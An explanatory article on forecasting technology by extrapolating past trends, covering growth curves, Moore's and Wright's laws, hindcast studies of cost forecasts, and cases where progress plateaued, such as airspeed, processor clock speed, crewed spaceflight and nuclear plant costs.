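# Forecasting technology from past exponential trends: when acceleration persists and when it plateaus

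## What does it mean to forecast a technology from its past growth?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what a machine, material or technique will be able to do, and when. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it grew into an organised discipline after the Second World War because the American government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. Some forecasters collect the judgements of experts. Others measure how a technology has improved and extrapolate, assuming the trend will continue. The National Research Council warns that if the forces behind the trend change substantially, the old data may no longer support a useful forecast.

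Forecasters have extended trend lines for aircraft speed, the number of components on a computer chip and the price of solar panels. Some have also used past trends to predict when machines will reach human-level general intelligence.

### Metrics and growth curves

A trend forecast needs a metric, the quantity plotted over time, such as top speed or cost per watt. Any metric leaves something out. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, point out that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost, and that no single number sums up its performance. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, which let them compare 62 technologies as different as beer and transistors. They concede that the unit itself may change, since a transistor on a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate transistors of earlier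 decades.

Many metrics have grown exponentially for long periods, that is, by a constant percentage per unit of time. Suppose a memory card holds 1 gigabyte when it first goes on sale, and its capacity doubles every two years. After ten years it holds 32 gigabytes. The first two years added 1 gigabyte and the last two added 16, so an ordinary graph shows a long, nearly flat stretch and then a steep climb. On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, so the steps from 1 to 2 and from 16 to 32 have the same height, and the points lie on a straight line. The time an exponentially growing metric takes to double is its doubling time. The memory card's doubling time of two years corresponds to growth of about 41% a year. At 7% a year, doubling takes about ten years.

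Not every growing metric follows an exponential. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out almost exponential, slows after a midpoint called the inflection point, and approaches a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level of the metric, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Shape on a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|---|
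| Exponential | x = a · e^(g·t) | g, constant | Straight line |
| Logistic | x = K / (1 + e^(−g·(t − m))) | g · (1 − x/K), falling towards zero | Nearly straight at first, then bending over until flat |
| Hyperbolic | x = c / (s − t) | x/c, rising with x | Bending upward, vertical at date s |

In these formulas, x is the metric, t is time in years, and e is the constant 2.718. The value at time zero is a, the ceiling is K, and the date of the inflection point is m. The hyperbola reaches infinity at date s, and the constant c sets its scale. The rate g compounds continuously, so the exponential doubles every 0.69/g years.

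The growth-rate column shows why an S-curve is hard to recognise early. A logistic metric at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its initial rate. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of that rate, and the rate doesn't fall by half until the metric reaches half its ceiling, the inflection point.

### Two meanings of acceleration

In everyday language, a technology accelerates when each year adds more than the year before, whether in miles per hour, components or gigabytes. Exponential growth always accelerates in this sense, although its percentage rate stays constant. Saying that the percentage rate is also rising is a much stronger claim. "Rising growth rate" is a clearer name for this, and hyperbolic growth is the standard example.

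A metric can accelerate even while its percentage growth rate falls, as the speed of propeller airliners did. Lundberg (1962), in *Speed and Safety in Civil Aviation*, put the annual rise in airliner speed at more than 5% around 1925 and about 4% around 1950. A 5% rise adds 5 mph a year to the speed of a 100 mph aircraft, while a 4% rise adds 12 mph a year to that of a 300 mph aircraft.

Assuming that a growth rate will keep rising can produce very strange forecasts. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) plotted the top speed of human transport from walking through horses, ships, trains and aeroplanes to rockets. The curve bent upward even on logarithmic paper. Stine extended it and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", adding that this might be too conservative. In a mailing-list post titled *STINE*, the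 writer Damien Broderick (1997) objected that the curve just joined four or five separate histories. Stine himself had noticed that each kind of vehicle levelled off near its practical limit before a new kind took over. The upward bend therefore depended on a supply of new vehicles, each much faster than the last, and the past data could not guarantee that another would arrive. The extended curve also rose past the speed of light, which no vehicle can exceed.

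### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is a common example in discussions of technological trends. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and predicted that it would rise from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based the prediction on a line through only five data points, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years.

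Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. As Mishina explains in *Learning by New Experiences*, the points fell on a straight line when both axes were logarithmic, which implies a fixed percentage drop per doubling. Solar panels are the best-known modern case. Their price fell by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves* (2023).

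Moore's law describes progress as a function of time, while Wright's law describes it as a function of cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues write Wright's law as y = B · x^(−w), where y is unit cost, x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. To forecast when cost will reach a given level, the forecaster must also predict production. If the price of solar panels falls 20% with each doubling of capacity, halving it takes about three doublings. That is six years if capacity doubles every two years, and fifteen if it doubles every five.

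### From a curve to a date

A trend forecast usually aims at something other than the metric itself. The forecaster wants to know when a target will arrive, such as cheap clean power or an intelligent machine, and uses the metric as a stand-in. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The metric keeps growing as it has grown before.
2. It therefore reaches a certain value, the threshold, on a certain date.
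3. Reaching the threshold amounts to reaching the target.

The date in the middle step is very sensitive to the growth rate. Suppose that a metric stands 1,000 times short of its threshold at the end of 2026. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the metric needs just under ten of them. With a doubling time of one year it arrives in late 2036, and with a doubling time of two years in late 2046. In general,

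wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value).

An error in the doubling time changes the forecast wait proportionally, while an error in the threshold has less effect. If a forecast requires ten doublings and the threshold is really ten times higher, the metric needs 3.3 more doublings, which lengthens the wait by a third. Moore's prediction also required about ten doublings, from 50 components to 65,000. If he had assumed a doubling every two years instead of every year, the predicted date would have been about 1985 instead of 1975.

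The choice of curve can matter even more. Suppose several metrics have the same level today and are all growing at a rate that would double them in a year. An exponential metric would take ten years to rise 1,000-fold. A logistic metric would take eleven if its ceiling were 2,000 times its present value, but would never get there if its ceiling were 500 times. A hyperbolic metric would take less than a year and a half.

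### The case of supersonic travel

Around 1960, many people expected that ordinary passengers would soon fly faster than sound, and this forecast shows how each step can go wrong. The metric is the cruising speed of airliners, and a reasonable threshold is Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, or about 1,320 mph at cruising altitude. Lundberg reproduced a curve that the engineer Eugen Sänger had drawn in 1955, on which long-range transports passed Mach 2 in about 1969, Mach 3 around 1972 and Mach 5 by the end of the 1970s. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, describes a general conviction in the American aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force that a supersonic airliner was "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation".

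For nearly all airliners, cruising speed stopped increasing. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 585 mph by Lundberg's figures. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* puts the fastest contemporary transports at 570 mph and reports no material change in 45 years.

Even if airliner speeds had kept growing, the date of Mach 2 airliners would have been uncertain, because the record up to 1960 supported more than one growth rate. At the 4% a year of the late propeller era, airliners starting from the speed of the 707 would have reached Mach 2 in about 1979. A forecaster who measured growth from the propeller airliners of 1950, which flew at roughly 300 mph, to the 707 would have found a rate of 8.7% a year and predicted Mach 2 in about 1968, close to Sänger's date. But that higher rate comes from treating a single jump, the switch from propellers to jets, as a steady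 trend. Forecasts can also be too late as well as too early. Sänger's curve for crewed vehicles reached orbital speed in about 1971, but the first person went into orbit in 1961.

The Anglo-French Concorde carried paying passengers at Mach 2 from 1976 until, as Gizmodo recounts, its last flight in 2003. It never brought supersonic travel to the general public, largely for reasons that a speed curve does not measure. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, the institute that supplied the market estimates for the rival American project had concluded that the project had no economic justification. Congress ended it in 1971, and in 1972 the aviation regulator prohibited commercial jets from making sonic booms over land.

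Lundberg argued as early as 1962 that flight speed was a poor measure of progress in aviation. In Lundberg's view, the purpose of an airline system was to carry as many people as possible from door to door, safely, cheaply and with little harm to people on the ground. Even journey time depends only partly on flight speed. A 3,000-mile flight takes 5.1 hours at 585 mph and 2.3 hours at Mach 2. With two hours added for getting to and from the airports and waiting there, the total falls from 7.1 hours to 4.3, so more than doubling the flight speed cuts the journey time by about 40%.

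The metric partly determines which step failed. Typical airliner speed stopped rising after the first big jets, so a forecaster who extrapolated it was wrong about the growth. The speed of the fastest airliner in service kept rising until Concorde, so a forecaster who extrapolated that could have been roughly right about the curve and wrong only in thinking that one Mach 2 airliner meant Mach 2 travel for everybody.

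The same kind of curve has also given a correct answer. By Stine's account, written afterwards, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve in 1953 and predicted from it that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957. The Soviet satellite Sputnik did so that October. Reaching that speed was almost the same as reaching orbit, because an object that moves fast enough in the right direction above the atmosphere is in orbit. Stine also expected that by 1970 engineers might build a computer with four billion circuits, the number he attributed to the human brain. But no physical law guaranteed that a computer with that many circuits would think, and Stine left open whether it would.

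## How accurate have forecasts from past trends been?

A fairer test of trend forecasting applies one rule to many technologies and counts every error, because single cases such as Sputnik and the supersonic airliner can't show how often forecasts succeed. Researchers do this with hindcasts, in which they forecast the years after some past date using only earlier data, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Most of the large tests forecast unit cost.

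### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated technological progress as a random walk with drift. Their model follows y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year y changes by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

An improving technology has a negative drift, μ. If μ is −0.10, cost falls by roughly 10% in a typical year. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how erratically the cost changes.

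The traditional approach fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats every departure from the line as temporary, so an unusually cheap year has no effect on later ones. In a random walk, each shock is permanent because the next year's progress starts from the current cost. Over a long forecast, these shocks accumulate.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average yearly change of the past m years:

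forecast for τ years ahead = y(t) + τ · (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m

Only the first and last costs in the window affect the estimated drift, because the changes in between cancel out.

Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and over τ years their variance adds up to τ · K². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks distorted it. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and extending it τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

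expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m).

Farmer and Lafond also multiply this by (m − 1)/(m − 3) when they measure errors against an estimated K, since a forecaster doesn't know K exactly. The square root of the bracket is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock:

| Past yearly changes used (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
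| 15 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

A longer record of past data makes a forecast for 20 years ahead much more accurate but barely improves one for next year. Even an unlimited record would not remove the error caused by future shocks.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 cost records and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. These included transistors, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer, American milk and many industrial chemicals. From every possible starting year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs in every later year of the record. They chose five changes because many records were short and a small window allowed more forecasts. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead.

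Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the volatility they had estimated for that technology at that time. This let them compare errors for milk, whose price barely fluctuates, with errors for DNA sequencing, whose cost has fallen fast and erratically. The average squared error after this adjustment grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but was about twice as large as predicted.

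They attributed the excess error to runs of good and bad years. When they let part of each shock carry over into the following year, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. The match is partly due to fitting, since they chose the strength of the carry-over (0.63) to match the errors, and the individual records suggested a weaker one (about 0.25). Still, adjusting this one number was enough to reproduce both the growth of the errors over 20 horizons and their spread around each forecast.

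Raising the window from 4 changes to 16 reduced the errors about as much as the formula predicts. The older data should have helped less if improvement rates had been changing over time. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but they found some evidence that technologies improved slightly more slowly than predicted beyond that. Few records were long enough to test this, though such a bias would be expected if some of the trends were starting to slow.

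### The solar forecast

As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules (the panels without installation), which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15.

For 2030, τ is 17, so the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. The bracket in the error formula is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.76 in the logarithm of the price. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this to about 1.03. An error twice that size multiplies or divides the price by about eight, so the 95% range is roughly $0.02 to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

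The range is wide partly because solar's record is more erratic than most of the 53 technologies', with module costs straying far enough from their trend line in the early 2000s to raise the estimated volatility. At a drift of 0.10 a year, an error of 1.03 equals about ten years of normal progress. Someone using the same data in 2013 to predict when modules would reach $0.15 could have given 2030 as the central date, but would have had to allow for an error of roughly a decade.

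By 2019, solar prices had fallen a little further than the central path. The same calculation gives $0.45 per watt for that year, with a 95% range from $0.16 to $1.29, while Our World in Data's figure is $0.38. The comparison is only rough because the two price series come from different sources. Quartz reported that solar prices then rose slightly in early 2021, when the cost of polysilicon, the main raw material, rose sharply.

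### Does it help to know production?

Farmer and Lafond forecast cost from time alone, as in Moore's law. If costs fall because producers learn from production, Wright's law, which forecasts cost from cumulative production, should be more accurate.

Nagy and colleagues compared six rules on their 62 technologies, whose records ran from 10 to 39 years. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on the current year's output and so reflects economies of scale. The other two rules combined Wright's law with either Goddard's or Moore's. For each starting year, they fitted every rule to the earlier data and measured the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost.

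Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse on short forecasts, while Moore's law and the Wright–Goddard combination did somewhat worse on long ones. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Wright–Moore combination from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but produced large and inconsistent errors on data not used to fit it. For the other five, the square root of the error grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

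The near tie can be explained by a relationship that the economist Devendra Sahal first pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same number of years, so a fixed percentage fall in price per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their records. For solar power, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that generation grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years. If each doubling cuts the price by 20%, the price falls by about 11% a year, close to the 10% that Farmer and Lafond measured directly.

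In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used Farmer and Lafond's method to repeat the comparison on 51 products and technologies. They rewrote Wright's law so that the yearly change in cost depends on the yearly change in cumulative production, plus a shock. They showed mathematically that if production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same expected error. Wright's law does better only when production growth fluctuates a lot, because the fluctuations make it easier to measure how cost responds. In the historical data, cumulative production grew smoothly, and Wright's law did only slightly better.

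Even that small lead overstates how useful Wright's law is for predicting a date, because Lafond and colleagues supplied the forecasts with the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. But if production does cause costs to fall, Wright's law, unlike Moore's law, can help a government estimate what would happen if it paid for faster deployment.

### Trend forecasts against experts and energy models

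A trend forecast with a tenfold error may still be the best available, so its accuracy should be compared with that of other methods, most obviously expert judgement. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected past expert estimates, generated trend forecasts for the same technologies using four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The technologies were nuclear electricity, onshore and offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that splits water to make hydrogen).

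The actual costs fell within the trend methods' ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges. The trend methods' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from CMCC, one of the institutes involved. Both approaches overestimated the 2019 cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets across the whole energy sector shifted towards clean power. If so, the six results partly reflect the same event. The forecasts also looked no more than ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding that trend methods beat experts in general.

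The experts' narrow ranges fit a wider pattern. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence. The errors run in both directions. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Social pressure may push experts towards caution when progress is fast. A researcher told Quartz that anyone predicting an 80% fall in ten years would risk ridicule, even though this had already happened with solar.

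Large computer models of the economy and energy system did badly on solar too. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year, which takes a cost of $100 down to $20 over ten years, compared with $77 at 2.6%. The modellers meant these figures as projections under particular assumptions, not as forecasts, but climate policy relies on them anyway. Way and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limits the modellers had set, including "floor costs" below which solar costs could not fall in the models. Actual costs have since fallen below several of these floors.

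Way and colleagues also used Wright's law to forecast costs, with error ranges, from successive past dates for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. Like Lafond and colleagues, they used actual later deployment as an input. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and volatile.

Short records are a general problem for trend methods, since the newest technologies have the least history. *The structure of technological learning*, another study of electrolysers, shows that forecasts can differ materially even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. The results depend partly on whether one region's producers learn from production elsewhere. Experts may be more useful here if they are asked about a technology's characteristics. According to *Experience rates of current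 and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed customising, then used the answers to choose a learning rate from past technologies of a similar type. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

### How much evidence is there?

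Researchers have written a lot about technology forecasting but have seldom checked the forecasts. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues searched for English-language work from 1990 to 2022 that extrapolated technological trends. They found 5,498 records and kept 327 for full reading after screening titles and abstracts. They included only the 25 articles that described their method and data clearly and tested their forecasts on data not used to fit the model.

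At least seven of the 25 studies forecast the number of patents or scientific papers, which may have little to do with how well a technology works. Others use very little data. One fitted curves to the efficiency of a type of light-emitting diode from 1999 to 2002 and tested them on the next four years. Another used 16 airliner models for fitting and eight for testing. Among the broader studies, Sood and colleagues (2012) compared forecasting rules on 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and lighting. A "step and wait" model, in which performance jumps and then stays flat for a time, predicted the last five years better than Moore's law did. Smooth exponential growth may not be the best description of change over a few years, at least for performance.

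The review missed some relevant work, since neither Nagy and colleagues nor Lafond and colleagues are among the 25. Adding them would change little, because their data and Farmer and Lafond's overlap heavily, and much of it comes from one collection, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. The three papers' results are similar partly because they cover many of the same technologies.

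### The problem of selection

The main objection to these tests is that the database may contain mostly successful technologies. A technology enters it only if someone recorded its cost for years, and people have little reason to keep tracking a product that never got cheaper or soon vanished from the market. Nagy and colleagues used every record they could find with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which excluded any technology that disappeared sooner.

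Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 more series because their improvement was not statistically significant:

- **Energy:** nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, gas-fired power stations, onshore gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol
- **Food:** American corn and refined cane sugar
- **Chemicals and metals:** magnesium, carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid and sodium hydrosulfite
- **Household goods:** free-standing gas ranges

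Only crude oil and nuclear electricity tended to get more expensive, by about 1% and 13% a year. Some of the others were getting cheaper, but too erratically to establish a trend from a short record. Brazilian ethanol, for example, got about 5% cheaper each year.

Farmer and Lafond justify the filter by saying that their subject is improving technologies. But they applied it to each technology's complete record, including the years to be forecast. Suppose a technology became cheaper for ten years and more expensive for the next ten. A forecaster at the halfway point would have predicted that the price would keep falling and been badly wrong. Yet over the full 20 years the technology would show no significant improvement, so the filter would remove it and the test would leave out those forecast errors.

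The dates of the records may also matter. Of the 53 remaining series, 39 are for chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock, which made the raw materials for many plastics and other chemicals much more expensive.

The researchers have partial answers. Farmer and Lafond kept several series in which the trend clearly changed, so their measured errors include some reversals. They also repeated the analysis on 10,000 random halves of the data and found that errors grew in the same way each time. Nagy and colleagues argue that in a large and varied collection, the biases of individual records should be random and largely cancel out. These points answer the worry that a few odd series produced the result, but not the worry about selection, because a bias shared by all the series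 would also appear in every random half.

Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted cost of the great majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. But they claim that a select group of technologies improves exponentially, at remarkably steady rates.

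The hindcasts give a reasonable estimate of the forecast error to expect for a technology that has been improving for a decade or more, although the true error is probably somewhat larger. They can't be used to estimate how likely it is that a technology chosen at random, or one that has improved for only a few years, will keep improving.

### Forecasting a cost and forecasting a capability

These hindcasts all test the first step of a trend forecast, the assumption that the metric will keep growing as before. The large ones covered only unit cost, up to about 20 years ahead. None tested whether a new capability appeared when the metric crossed a threshold, which would require a collection of past cases in which forecasters had named the threshold in advance.

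A few of the articles that Tsai and colleagues reviewed do predict dates. Cho and Anderson (2017) used data on 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978 to predict the release years of 11 later tanks, based on each later tank's gun, horsepower, weight and crew size. The predictions were off by an average of 3.3 years. But the later tanks were improved versions of a familiar machine, and the researchers already knew their specifications.

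Sevilla and Riedel (2020) came closer to forecasting a new capability. They combined the size and error rate of quantum computers into one index, extended its trend, and estimated a less than 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, would exist before 2039. They validated the trend against past data. But the date also depends on how large and reliable a machine the task requires, and a more efficient code-breaking algorithm would bring it forward even if the trend stayed the same.

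## Which technologies stopped improving, and why?

The hindcasts mostly covered technologies that kept getting cheaper, so they are a poor guide to how progress ends, and individual histories are more useful. Airspeed, processor clock speed and the reach of crewed spaceflight grew quickly and then almost stopped growing. For decades, the cost of nuclear plants rose and the number of new drugs per research dollar fell. These five cases are well known because progress disappointed people, so they can help explain why trends break, but not how often.

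### Airspeed

The official airspeed record, which covers crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, rose fastest just before it plateaued. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average gain at 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s and 129 mph a year from then until 1965. In the fast period the record rose from 822 mph to 2,070 mph, or about 10% a year. In July 1976 an SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 mph, only 6% above the 1965 record. Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still lists it as the fastest crewed jet.

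The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the curve of airspeed records to three or four technologies that levelled off in turn, a pattern Stine had noticed in vehicles generally. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips, which move faster than the aircraft, approach the speed of sound. The record stood at 469 mph in 1939, and the first jet to break it flew at 606 mph in 1945. Jets were then limited by heat. At three times the speed of sound, air compression makes an aircraft's skin too hot for ordinary aluminium alloys, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

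Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of the last technology, the ramjet, at about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph). A ramjet uses the aircraft's forward motion to compress incoming air. The figure is too low for ramjets in general, which have driven missiles much faster. The SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly as ramjets at high speed. The rocket-powered X-15, a crewed winged aircraft launched from a bomber in flight, also flew faster, reaching 4,520 mph in 1967.

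By then governments had lost their main reasons to pay for faster jets. Anti-aircraft missiles had made high-flying bombers vulnerable, and in 1961 President Kennedy cut the Mach 3 B-70 bomber back to a research project. Ballistic missiles were also far faster than any bomber. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a military payload could cross the Atlantic at 288 knots by aeroplane in 1945 and at about 10,000 knots by missile in 1957. Satellites later took over much of the spy planes' work.

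Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engines and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for their successors. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, but Kennedy made his decision on the B-70 four years before the 1965 record.

The speed of the fastest airliner in service peaked with Concorde and has since fallen. British Airways and Air France together flew only 14 Concordes. After a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000, the aircraft returned to service late in 2001, during a slump in air travel. Both airlines retired it in 2003 because of low passenger numbers and rising maintenance costs. Concorde's fastest flight from New York to London took 2 hours 53 minutes. A British Airways 747 set a subsonic record of 4 hours 56 minutes on the same route in 2020, with help from a storm (AirlineRatings, *British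 Airways 747 sets New York-London subsonic record*). Lundberg and the American market analysts had given economic reasons for doubting supersonic airliners long before any entered service.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of timed steps it performs per second. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz (million steps per second). By late 2004, the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz. Clock speed grew about 30% a year over those 33 years, and about 40% a year from 1993 to 2004. Over the next two decades, it grew about 2.5% a year. The fastest desktop processor that Intel released in 2024 peaks at 6,200 megahertz, and only in short bursts.

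The earlier growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974, now known as Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses when switching is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power therefore changes by (1/k) · (1/k²) · k = 1/k². Its area shrinks by k² too, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. A typical generation of chips had a k of about 1.4, which meant twice as many transistors in the same space, running 40% faster, with no extra heat.

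By around 2005, engineers could no longer cut the voltage V in step with a transistor's dimensions, because a transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage rises exponentially as the voltage at which it switches on falls. If V stays fixed while everything else follows the rule, each transistor uses as much power as before, and power per square millimetre rises by a factor of k², doubling with each generation. Chip makers avoided this mainly by holding clock speeds nearly constant. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, but few customers would pay for such cooling.

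Engineers correctly identified the cause of the plateau in advance, but many expected to work around it for longer than they could. Dennard's paper had noted that leakage does not scale like a transistor's other properties, and in 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that chips were on course to reach the power density of a nuclear reactor. Intel nevertheless hoped to take the Pentium 4 design to about 10 gigahertz, and did not cancel a 4-gigahertz version until October 2004.

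Processors kept improving on another metric, the number of cores, which are separate processing units on one chip. Intel and AMD began selling desktop processors with two cores in 2005, and large server chips now have more than a hundred. Engineers also kept fitting more transistors onto each chip. An essay in *Communications of the ACM* describes this as a common pattern, in which companies switch to another technology when the old one passes its inflection point, so growth continues.

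Adding processor cores speeds up only the work that a program can divide among them. If a tenth of a task must run in sequence, 16 cores finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. A clock-speed forecast made in 2000 would therefore have misled someone who needed a sequential program to run faster much more than someone planning weather simulations, which divide well among cores.

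### The reach of crewed spaceflight

In 1961, Yuri Gagarin flew 327 km from Earth, farther than anyone before him. The crew of Gemini 11 reached 1,369 km in 1966, Apollo 8 about 377,000 km in 1968 and Apollo 13 just over 400,000 km in 1970. Almost all of the growth came from Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to the Moon, but averaged over those nine years, the record distance doubled every ten or eleven months. A forecaster who extended that rate would have expected people to reach the distance of Mars at its closest in about 1976.

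For more than fifty years after Apollo 17 returned in December 1972, nobody travelled farther from Earth than about 1,400 km, the height that the private Polaris Dawn flight reached in 2024. NASA designed its Artemis programme to take crews back to the Moon, but a flight around the Moon takes them only about as far from Earth as Apollo 13 went.

Crewed Moon landings ended in 1972 because the United States had achieved its goal of reaching the Moon before the Soviet Union, and politicians saw little reason to keep paying. The rockets worked, no new physical obstacle had appeared, and NASA had enough hardware for more landings when it cancelled the last three in 1970. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, three years before the first landing, and fell to about 1% by 1975.

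The plateau was therefore visible in the inputs before it appeared in the metric. NASA had also decided in 1968 to stop producing the Saturn V, the rocket that took crews to the Moon. Yet in 1969 a group appointed by President Nixon proposed landing people on Mars in the 1980s. Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle, which could not leave low Earth orbit. Exploration continued with robots, and the probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is now more than 25 billion km from Earth.

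### The construction cost of nuclear plants

Nuclear construction is a harder case for trend forecasting because costs in several countries rose as builders gained experience. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those begun ten years later cost nine times as much, an increase of about 25% a year. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest.

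American reactor construction costs appeared to fall until about 1967. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, accept that costs fell among the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, and again among plants that utilities bought under turnkey contracts from 1964 to 1967. They argue that these reactors were too different from later ones to support a forecast. Costs later rose, so a forecast that extended the early trend would have got even the direction wrong.

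Much of the later increase came from labour, especially expensive professional labour. The Institute for Progress cites a study by Eash-Gates and colleagues, who traced 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1988 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Greater use of materials explains much less, since Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that quantities rose by 25–50% between the early 1970s and 1980.

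Regulation was one reason for the extra labour. The number of official guides on acceptable nuclear design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants. Crews then had to remove finished work, which delayed other crews. In a 1980 study, construction workers lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed at least 30% of the cost increase to regulation. But some of the new rules dealt with real dangers, such as earthquakes, which designers had not considered until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

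The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 worsened these problems, but they had started earlier. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Utilities could also see the trend in their own cost estimates, which rose during construction. A 1982 analysis of 75 American plants found that final costs were two to four times the first estimates.

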